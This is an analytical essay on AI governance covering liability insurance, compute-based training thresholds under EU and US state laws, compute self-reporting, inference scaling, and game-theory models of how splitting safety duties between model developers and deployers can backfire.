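In the earlier example, if the yearly risk is 2%, an insurer covering the whole $10 billion would need to charge at least $200 million a year, or $100 million once the client took the precaution. The client would spend $30 million on the precaution to get that discount. But the insurer has to see the precaution and know how much it reduces the risk. If it charges everyone the same, insurance makes the client less careful, which economists call moral hazard.

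Trout found that insurers don't always make companies safer. Car insurers fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. But other insurers have set prices too low in order to win customers, or encouraged clients to treat requirements as a formality and hide information. He expects insurers to be most useful for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because competition and customers do least to prevent those.

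Insurers are reluctant to cover these risks. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and limit the payment for any one claim. Some insurers are also excluding AI from ordinary policies, and in late 2025 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. However, brokers expected existing policies to pay for most AI losses seen so far, and *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that insurers such as Munich Re's HSB have begun selling AI liability cover.

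Excluding AI harm from insurance doesn't always weaken deterrence, because a rich company without cover bears its own losses and so has a strong reason to be careful. But no insurer inspects that company, and a company close to bankruptcy remains as poorly deterred as before. The theory that insurers will police AI therefore fails wherever they decline to sell cover.

### Three remedies

Legislators could make insurance compulsory. If the firm with $1 billion had to buy $2 billion of cover on top, the precaution would save it $20 million in premiums and $10 million in its own expected losses, matching the $30 million cost. Evidence for this approach comes from Texas, which required oil and gas producers to post a bond or buy insurance against environmental damage. Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small producers cut their output and their environmental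 record improved.

Insurers can estimate the odds of an oil well accident from a long history of past ones, but they have no comparable record for AI catastrophes. They might charge so much that they effectively decide who can develop AI, or offer cheap policies that exclude the worst cases. Trout would require insurance only for catastrophic risks at a few major developers, and have one specialised insurer cover them all, ideally one the developers own jointly. He would bar each company from insuring itself through a subsidiary, since it would only be moving its own money around.

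Punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, can make up for cases that never reach court. If victims recover only 20% of the harm, making the company pay five times the damages restores its full incentive to prevent harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a version for AI in which a company would pay extra for a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that it pays while it still can. But juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the actual damages will be constitutional. A larger award also adds no deterrence if ordinary damages would already take everything the firm owns.

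Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Victims don't need to work out which precaution it should have taken, which is hard when the cause is somewhere in a neural network. They still have to prove causation and collect from a company that may have no money. Critics add that users can prevent some accidents more easily than developers, and will be less careful if somebody else always pays. Courts can reduce an award when the victim was careless, but that brings back some of the argument over fault that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

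### The case for leaving it to the courts

State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that new technology seldom needs new law. When passenger elevators appeared, courts applied the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Legislatures added detailed rules that aged badly, such as a 1901 Minnesota law that required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Judges can rule after seeing how a product hurts somebody, so they don't have to predict the harm as legislators do.

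Dickinson admits that it can be impossible to say which design choice made a self-driving car swerve when nothing was in its way, but he thinks the common law can handle such cases too. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone has been careless. In litigation over Toyota cars that suddenly accelerated, a judge let the case continue even though the plaintiffs' expert couldn't identify the exact software fault. Courts could also extend strict liability, or compare an AI's safety record with those of people and other systems doing the same task.

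The Character.AI ruling supports Dickinson, since the judge needed no AI statute to let the case proceed. But case law develops slowly, especially when companies settle. Until appeals courts rule on causation and foreseeability, a developer has to guess what an accident will cost it, which weakens the fourth condition. Dickinson answers that a legislature would also be guessing, and that a bad statute is hard to repeal.

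His argument is weaker on compensation. He thinks it is more efficient for victims who can't prove fault to rely on their own insurance than to make the company pay. That would compensate them but give the company no reason to take the precaution. Courts can make fault easier to prove, but they can't require a company to hold assets or buy insurance before anyone has been hurt. If companies that can't pay damages turn out to cause much of the harm, a legislature would have to act.

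## Compute reporting and training thresholds

Legislators who want to prevent harm from AI have to decide which companies to oversee. For the most advanced models, legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly decided by the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A company that exceeds a set number of FLOP, called a compute threshold, takes on legal duties such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting incidents.

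For a training compute threshold to work, models that take more computation to train have to be more dangerous, companies have to estimate and report their computation honestly, and they must not change how they build models just to stay below the threshold.

### Why legislators count computation

In 2020, researchers described "scaling laws" for language models, under which performance improves predictably with training compute, training data and the number of parameters. Danger is much harder to measure. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials write that they can't list every ability that would make a model general-purpose. Training compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number, which companies can estimate fairly easily.

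Companies also know early how much computation a training run will use, because they have to reserve chips before it starts. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and about 290 to reach 10²⁶, which no company would do by accident. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that policy researchers think computation is easier to detect and restrict than data or algorithms because the chips are scarce and use a lot of power.

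| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Reporting safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶, and over $100 million in training costs | Safety duties for developers | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³, as a guideline | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Applies since August 2025 |
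| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵, as a presumption | Model evaluations, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025 |
| California, New York and Illinois safety laws | 10²⁶ | Incident reports and, for large companies, safety frameworks | California's applies; the others start in January 2027 |

The American order was revoked before it could provide much evidence about compute reporting. No known model had crossed its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI training, identifies the first model to cross it as Grok-3 in its projection *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.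 Ansari thinks the order proved that governments can administer compute reporting, but this overstates the evidence, since no known model crossed the threshold while the order was in force.

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether the law should focus on the cost and computation behind a system instead of its actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same training threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

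### What counts towards the total

The EU counts computation cumulatively. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the total includes pre-training (the long first stage, on general text), generating synthetic training data, and fine-tuning (a shorter stage on specially chosen data). California also counts the computation a developer uses for fine-tuning and other material changes to an earlier model.

The Commission accepts estimates based on the hardware or on the model's design. The hardware estimate works like the 10,000-chip example. For the other, a common approximation for standard language models is

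computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates the same figure.

The 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models covers only models that generate language, or images or video from text. It is a guideline, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, and a model below the threshold still counts if its abilities are unusually broad. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold and raised it after a public consultation, because the models it had used as examples at the lower level were academic and nonprofit research projects.

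A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Even then, according to the European Commission, the company has to document only its own changes and new training data. Very few companies will ever use that much computation to modify a model, as the Commission intended.

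### Whether computation tracks risk

Training compute predicts capability fairly well among models from the same period, but less well across periods. Inflection-2, from November 2023, took about 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for the most advanced models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well on standard tests as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

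The link between training compute and capability is also loose among the largest models. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. According to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, possibly because it lacked other companies' improvements in training methods. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so some models released in 2026 may well have used more.

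Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 22 more that it thinks fall below that threshold but can't rule out. The newest of them date from about mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the research group GovAI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. That is too many for a threshold the EU meant to pick out models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.

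One way to fix this is to raise the threshold, but whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the leading models has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to identify models that could help someone make a biological weapon has to fall, because better methods reduce the computation needed for the same ability each year. Suppose that computation falls by a factor of three every year. A dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, and a company could then build it without crossing the threshold in any of the three states. The EU's definition of systemic risk supports a rising threshold because it refers to the most advanced models, while California's definition of catastrophic risk supports a falling one because it refers to deaths and damage. Most of the debate has been about raising the threshold.

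### Whether companies report honestly

All of these laws rely on companies' own figures. In the EU, the United States and Britain, Ansari found no independent technical check on whether reported computation is accurate or whether companies have disclosed every relevant training run. In November 2026 several civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute use. The groups objected that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

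Outsiders can check a company's compute figure if it publishes its model's size and training data, as many developers of open models do. Otherwise they have to guess. Epoch AI estimates computation from a model's test scores, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose true figures it knew. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model that actually took 7.9 × 10²⁴, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Estimates this rough would make it hard to contradict a company that reported 9 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 2 × 10²⁵.

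None of this shows that companies lie. Many engineers work on a training run of this size, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10²⁶ run costs around $100 million. Cloud providers keep billing records of which chips a customer used and for how long, and an investigator with legal powers could ask for them. The EU has had such powers since August 2026, but the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

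Software could help check companies' reports. Ansari describes programs that recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against companies that disguise their training, and they do worse when a company splits the work between several cloud providers. Chips that count their own operations would be harder to evade, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Until then, the assumption that companies report honestly remains untested, because hardly anyone could detect a false report near the threshold.

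### Whether companies build models to stay under the line

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways for a developer to get more ability from less counted computation, and propose a remedy for each.

| Method | What the developer does | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues training an existing model | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation |
| Reuse, including distillation | Trains a new model with the help of an existing one | Assume savings of up to about 10 times when calculating the total |
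| Expansion | Enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Assume savings of 20% to 76% |
| Computation at the time of use | Lets the model work longer on each answer | Take this computation into account |

The 15% figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error shrinks in proportion to *C*^−0.15, where *C* is the training computation. Cutting the error by 2%, the smallest improvement they could reliably detect, means multiplying *C* by

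0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or adding 14.4%, which they round up. They want to leave out ordinary fine-tuning, which usually costs less than 1% of the original training and is so common that no regulator could track it. The EU's one-third rule is looser, since by the same formula a third more computation cuts the error by about 4%.

Percentages like these will miss some important changes. The researchers cite a method that drastically improved a model's performance on some tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of the original computation. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's built-in safeguards, making it more dangerous without making it more capable.

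Distillation, where a new model learns from the output of a larger one, is harder to deal with. The EU counts the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic data, but not the computation used to train the larger model. In one comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation, a 2.5-fold saving. A regulator who assumed a tenfold saving for every distilled model would therefore cover many that are much less capable than the models the threshold is meant for. The regulator would also have to find out whether the developer had used distillation, and from which model. New York's original RAISE Act took a simpler approach, also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

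Nobody appears to have documented a company training a model to stay under a legal threshold, and Pistillo and Villalobos present this as a risk. Models have become cheaper to train for reasons that would have applied without any law. Companies spent heavily on finding more efficient training methods, and smaller models cost less to run. American export controls also limited the chips that Chinese developers could buy. DeepSeek-V3 is below the EU's threshold, but DeepSeek would have wanted to save computation anyway.

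The largest companies have little to gain from staying under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. They market their models as the best available, and most had published safety frameworks before any law required them. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3 and Anthropic about 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, both far above the threshold. A smaller company whose next model would take slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP has more reason to stay under. Epoch AI lists six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so some developers did go just over. But most of those models came out before the EU's duties applied, and the estimates are rough. A proper test would check whether models released since then cluster just below the threshold.

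### Computation at the time of use

Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have built models that reason at length before they answer. This takes more computation each time somebody uses the model, known as inference, and none of it counts towards a training threshold. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two, in which each tenfold increase is one "order of magnitude":

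effective orders of magnitude = training orders of magnitude + 0.7 × inference orders of magnitude

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses a tenth of the computation set by the EU's threshold. If a user spends 10,000 times the normal computation on a question, the model should perform like one trained with about 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or 10^26.8, FLOP, which is above every threshold in force.

Ord sets out the rule's limits. Extra thinking helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and much less with questions that people answer by intuition. Many techniques stop improving after a certain amount of computation, although developers keep raising that limit. Each answer also costs more, so fewer people can use the model at full strength. That makes widespread misuse less likely, but it doesn't stop a well-funded group that needs only a few very good answers.

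*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) examined thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none attached any duty to inference. The survey didn't cover US state laws, but their threshold of 10²⁶ operations also refers to training.

Ord sees no easy fix. A training threshold applies to a model, but a threshold that included inference would have to apply to each customer's use of the model. The developer may not know how customers use it, especially if they run it on their own computers. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models specially trained to benefit from long reasoning, but admits that it would make the rule more complicated and less clear.

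Ansari rates 20 ways that companies hosting models could instead monitor, verify or restrict inference. Major companies already run the underlying technology for 15 of them. But none would be adequate against a hostile government running a model itself, and watching individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that watching training runs does not.

The gap is smaller if developers use the extra computation during training. A company might have a model reason at length to produce high-quality data for its successor. The EU's total includes computation used to generate synthetic data, so it should include this use.

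### A first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argue that it should only be used to select models for evaluation, and that the evaluations should determine what the developer has to do. It is a better first filter than the alternatives they considered, because a company can measure it before the model exists and outsiders can in principle verify it. Testing a model's abilities gives better information, but somebody first has to decide which models to test.

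The EU's rules mostly follow this design. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross 10²⁵. It can argue at the same time that the model isn't among the most advanced, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, which would cover a model such as DeepSeek-V3 or a smaller one that reasons for a long time. The state laws have no comparable way to cover a model trained with less than 10²⁶, though California's Department of Technology must consider each year from 2027 whether to recommend new definitions.

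Using the threshold only to start the process addresses the complaint that a single number can't measure risk, but it doesn't solve the problem of scale. If 306 models crossed the threshold by 2028 and the evaluation unit still had 36 people, there would be more than eight models per person. Designation is also slower than an automatic rule, because someone has to notice the model first.

A threshold that rises with the largest training runs would cover fewer models. Epoch AI projects about 235 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030, but only about 11 that year trained with more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run. However, a model with a dangerous ability would no longer be covered once its rivals grew large enough, even though it was no safer.

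Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who studied the threshold for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. Epoch AI's list gives numerical estimates for 25 models, and of those only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would still be covered. The Commission would have to designate the other 23, including GPT-4o, individually if it still wanted the extra duties to apply to them.

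The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and the law requires it to do so when technology makes that necessary. It has been slow to do so. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on an update, and France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). A review was among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*), but by April it still hadn't committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In September Ansari listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force. A company that trains a model today with as much computation as GPT-4 took, about 2 × 10²⁵, therefore still has to notify the Commission and argue that its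 model is now far from the most advanced.

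## Which company in the supply chain carries the duty

Compute thresholds identify the companies that train the largest AI models, but many people use those models through other companies' products. A medical software company, for example, might adapt a general model from OpenAI or Anthropic to summarise doctors' notes. The developer trains and tests the general model, and the software company, as the deployer, checks how it performs in a clinic. Legislators who want the summaries to be safe can put the duty on the developer, the deployer or both.

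The deployer knows how doctors will use the product, which is a reason to give it the duty. But a rule for deployers alone works as intended only if developers keep doing as much for safety as before. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to show that a developer may do less, and that the finished product can be less safe than with no rule at all.

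Their paper appeared in PNAS on 20 July 2026, and PYMNTS covered it four days later in *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*. The result is purely theoretical. Laufer wrote in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model "is not a measure of any existing law".

### The fine-tuning game

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, an early draft, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) set out the simplest version of their fine-tuning game, so named because the deployer fine-tunes a general model. This version has one developer, one deployer and a single measure of safety.

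1. The regulator announces a minimum for the developer's safety level (θ₀), a minimum for the finished product (θ₁), or both.
2. The companies agree on the developer's share of the revenue, δ, which is between 0 and 1. The deployer gets 1 − δ.
3. The developer raises safety from 0 to β₀.
4. The deployer raises it further, to β₁, or leaves it at β₀.
5. The companies sell the product and split the revenue.

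Customers pay *r* for each unit of safety in the finished product, so total revenue is *r*β₁. Two more numbers, *c*₀ and *c*₁, measure how expensive safety work is for the developer and the deployer. The developer earns

U₀ = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

and the deployer earns

U₁ = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The squares mean that each further unit of safety costs more than the last. Either company can quit, and then both earn nothing.

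Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. An extra unit of safety earns the deployer 0.5. Adding *x* units costs it *x*², so the next unit costs 2*x*, and it stops when 2*x* = 0.5, at *x* = 0.25. The developer has the same costs and revenue share, so it also adds 0.25. Safety reaches 0.50, and each company receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

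Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.40 but requires nothing from the developer. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40 because the developer stops investing. If the developer adds nothing, the deployer has to supply the whole 0.40 itself or give up the product. It would supply it, because it would receive 0.20 and spend 0.16, and earning 0.04 is better than quitting. The developer then receives 0.20 and spends nothing, which is better than the 0.1875 it earned before.

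The developer has given up 0.05 in revenue to save 0.0625 in costs. Without the rule, this wouldn't have paid, because the deployer would still have added only 0.25 and the developer would have earned 0.125.

The developer earns half of θ₁ if it adds nothing, which is more than 0.1875 when θ₁ is above 0.375. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore backfires, cutting safety by up to a quarter. A lower minimum has no effect. A higher one raises safety but leaves the deployer with no profit, because the developer contributes only enough to keep the deployer from quitting.

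A legislator could easily set a minimum in that band. Companies can comply cheaply with a minimum slightly below what they already do, so it should meet the least opposition.

### Why sharing revenue matters

The developer benefits from safety that the deployer pays for. The larger the developer's share of the revenue, the more it spends on safety when there is no rule, and the more it can save by leaving the work to the deployer. In the same example, the rule backfires only between 0.45 and 0.50 if the developer gets 20% of the revenue, but between about 0.30 and 0.50 if it gets 80%.

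Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this shape, some minimum below the unregulated safety level backfires for every split that gives both companies a share. The 2026 paper extends the game to products that customers also value for their performance. A company that adds α of performance and β of safety pays

*a*α² + 2*k*αβ + *b*β²

where *a* and *b* measure the cost of each, and *k* measures how much work on one raises the cost of the other. If customers pay *r*ₚ for a unit of performance and *r*ₛ for a unit of safety, some minimum on the deployer alone backfires whenever both companies' costs satisfy

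*k* < the smallest of √(*ab*), *a* × *r*ₛ/*r*ₚ and *b* × *r*ₚ/*r*ₛ

Companies whose costs satisfy this would invest in both performance and safety without a rule. (The printed theorem sets the minimum just below β₀, the developer's own level. That appears to be a slip, since a minimum just below 0.25 has no effect in the example. The argument needs a minimum just below β₁.)

In further simulations, companies renegotiated the split once they knew the rule. Backfiring still occurred, but only in a narrow range of minimums and with a modest loss of safety.

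### Minimums for both companies

Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.50 from the developer and 1 in the finished product. Each company then adds 0.50 of safety, receives 0.50 in revenue and spends 0.25. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

| Minimum | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
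| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Finished product 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Finished product 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Developer 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer 0.50, finished product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Companies can gain from a rule that only takes options away from them, because without it they can't rely on each other to invest in safety. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue from it, so both do too little. They could promise each other to add 0.50, but the deployer moves last. Once the developer had added its 0.50, the deployer would earn more by adding 0.25 (a profit of 0.3125) than by keeping its promise (a profit of 0.25). The developer would be left with a profit of 0.125. It can foresee this, so it doesn't add the 0.50.

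A rule that binds both companies works as a commitment because the deployer can't back out of it. A contract could do the same if a court could tell whether the deployer had done its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

A joint rule can still backfire if the developer's minimum is too low. With minimums of 0.10 for the developer and 0.45 for the finished product, the developer adds only 0.10 and earns 0.215, and safety falls to 0.45. A developer minimum of 0.25, which is what it would choose anyway, rules out a backfire because the deployer always adds at least 0.25, so the product can't fall below 0.50. Legislators who are unsure where to set the deployer's minimum could therefore prevent a backfire by requiring developers to keep up their current practice.

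### A model that finds no backfiring

In October, Tsoy (2026) analysed a similar problem in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, using a separate model in which several competing deployers bargain with the developer over an access fee after the developer has invested in safety. Accidents cost the deployers money, and more safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. In this model, a minimum requirement for deployers never reduces the developer's investment.

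Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The most important change seems to be how a deployer reacts to the developer's work. In Laufer and colleagues' game, an unregulated deployer adds 0.25 to the product's safety regardless of what the developer has done, so the product becomes less safe if the developer does less. Tsoy's deployers have a target level of safety and make up whatever the developer leaves short.

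Suppose the target is 100 units of safety data. If the developer supplies the equivalent of 60, each deployer adds 40, and if the developer supplies only 50, each adds 50. A legal minimum of 90 makes no difference because the deployers would reach 100 anyway, so it gives the developer no new opportunity to save money at their expense.

A rule for developers has limited effect for the same reason. If the law makes the developer supply 80 instead of 60, each deployer cuts its contribution from 40 to 20 and the total stays at 100. As long as deployers are still adding safety data of their own, a moderate minimum for the developer does make the industry more profitable, because the developer's work serves every deployer at once. Tsoy finds that without a rule the developer may invest too little, since it doesn't collect the full value of its work in fees. Very strict rules could drive the developer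 out of the market.

Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies or bad advice, but not catastrophes. The two papers disagree about whether, when a developer releases a safer model, deployers cut back their own safety work, as in Tsoy's analysis, or carry on as before. Researchers could check which happens.

### Testing the assumptions

Laufer and colleagues treat safety as one number that either company can raise. But in the doctors' notes example, the developer works on training and general safeguards, while the deployer works on clinical checks and error monitoring. If the deployer can't replace the developer's work, it can't meet the minimum alone, and a developer that cuts back will lose the sale. That makes backfiring less likely. But Laufer and colleagues also assume that deployers never make a product less safe, although fine-tuning can remove safeguards. A rule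 for developers alone could therefore do worse than the table suggests.

The game also assumes that customers will pay for safety, which they may not. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, notes that Ford's 1956 safety campaign, which offered seat belts for an extra $9, gave the company no competitive edge. If customers won't pay for safety, companies won't invest in it without a rule, so a minimum standard can't lower it. A minimum can backfire only where the market already rewards safety to some extent, so a legislator who thinks the market ignores safety has little reason to fear backfiring.

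Both papers assume perfect compliance. If the deployer might instead ignore the 0.40 minimum, add only its usual 0.25 and sell the product anyway, the developer risks losing revenue by cutting back too far. In the example, the developer gains from cutting back only if the chance that the deployer ignores the minimum is below 20%. Above 20%, the developer keeps adding 0.25 and safety stays at 0.50. Weak enforcement would keep the minimum from backfiring in this case, but it would also make a stronger minimum less effective.

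Finally, no company enters the game or replaces another. The 0.40 minimum cuts the deployer's earnings by almost 80%, so the deployer would gain by switching to a rival developer that still adds 0.25. Laufer and colleagues agree that competition between developers could reduce backfiring. However, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a market in which deployers increasingly depend on a few very powerful providers. Free-riding also disappears when one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, because it has to do later any work it skips as developer.

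### What backfiring would look like in practice

Nobody appears to have documented AI regulation backfiring. To confirm that a rule for deployers had backfired, researchers would need to run the same safety tests on general models and finished products before and after it took effect. They would expect to find finished products clustered at the legal minimum, general models doing worse on the risks the rule covers, and deployers spending more. They would also have to show that the finished products were less safe than they would have been without the rule. A fall in the developer's safety spending wouldn't be enough evidence, since better methods could have made the same work cheaper.

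That counterfactual is hard to find because a developer usually sells one model to many industries, so a rule for one industry can also affect the unregulated industries that researchers might use for comparison. Suppose the developer in the example sells one model to a hospital supplier, a law firm and a bank, and the other numbers stay the same. Without a rule, all three products reach a safety level of 1. If the regulator sets a minimum of 0.90 for the hospital product alone, the developer cuts its own contribution from 0.75 to 0.50. The hospital product falls to 0.90, and the other two fall to 0.75. A researcher who used the law firm as a comparison would wrongly conclude that the rule had made the hospital product safer.

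Laufer and colleagues offer comparisons from other industries. Amazon has denied liability for fatal crashes involving its delivery contractors. California's Proposition 22 gave app-based drivers modest benefits while classifying them as contractors, and the platforms spent record sums to pass it. These cases show that powerful companies like rules that leave the main burden on someone else, but not that drivers or the public ended up worse off than with no rule.

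### How current laws divide the duties

Most AI laws regulate one end of the supply chain.

| Law | Duties on the model's developer | Duties on the company that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | None | Yearly bias audit, published results, notice to candidates |
| State companion chatbot laws | None, unless it runs the chatbot | Telling users that they are talking to an AI |
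| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Safety frameworks and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | None |
| EU AI Act | Documentation; for the most advanced models, also evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports | Disclosing deepfakes; from December 2027, duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |

New York City's law looks most like the deployer-only rule in the game, but it sets no limit on bias, so a software vendor can't count on employers to fix a biased tool. Some employers met their duty by posting an audit report from the vendor, so the rule for deployers gave the vendor more to do, which is the opposite of free-riding. Customers may be able to pass a duty back to a vendor that needs their business, though this is harder for a small company that buys from OpenAI.

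The EU comes closest to regulating both ends of the supply chain. A company that builds hiring software on another company's model is a deployer in the game, but under the AI Act it is the provider of its own high-risk system. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, most of the safety work the Act now requires falls on developers of the most advanced models. From December 2027, the risk of backfiring will be greatest in high-risk products that use models below the compute threshold, because those models' developers mainly have to provide documentation. The Act doesn't express its high-risk requirements as a single minimum, so it's hard to say whether they would be weak in the game's sense.

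In the United States, the federal government sets no minimum safety standard for developers. The Hoover Institution reports that a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and specified that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. The state frontier laws impose a weak duty on developers by requiring them to follow their own safety frameworks. If the Trump administration's challenges remove those laws, and hospitals, banks and employers must still meet their industries' standards, deployers would carry most of the legal duty for safety.

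## Predicting responses before a rule is passed

Legislators can find some weak assumptions in a draft by asking how each company would respond to its exact words. New York City officials, for example, could have noticed before the bias-audit rules took effect that employers could avoid them by giving the software's score less weight.

### Testing the chain on paper

1. Draw the chain from the rule to the reduction in harm, with an arrow for every change that has to happen. Add arrows between companies, since a duty on one can lead another to do less.
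2. Next to each arrow, name who has to act and what they would gain or lose by it.
3. Record the evidence for each arrow, and write "none" where there is none.
4. Find the arrow that matters most to the result.
5. Before the vote, write down what finding would show that this arrow is wrong.

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule requiring AI developers to mark the images their systems make and social media platforms to label those images, so that fewer people believe false stories. The limits in the last column are only examples.

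| Arrow | Who acts, and their motive | Evidence | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer marks the image | AI developers, to avoid a fine | Google, OpenAI, Meta and others signed the EU's marking commitments | One image in ten from popular tools has no mark |
| The mark survives until someone posts the image | People who post, some of whom want to hide the mark | Platforms commonly strip marks, so reposted images can arrive without them | Half of a sample of deepfakes have no readable mark |
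| The platform shows a label | Platforms, to avoid a fine, though labels may reduce engagement | Platforms labelled 61% of marked test uploads and 33% of deepfakes | Platforms label under 80% of marked test uploads after a year |
| The viewer notices the label | Viewers, who have little reason to look | Many people in focus groups had not noticed labels | Fewer than half of viewers recall a label they have just seen |
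| The viewer rejects the false story | Viewers, who may not connect the label with the story | In an experiment, labels raised rejection from 82.1% to 84.9% | On a real feed, labels raise rejection by less than one point |

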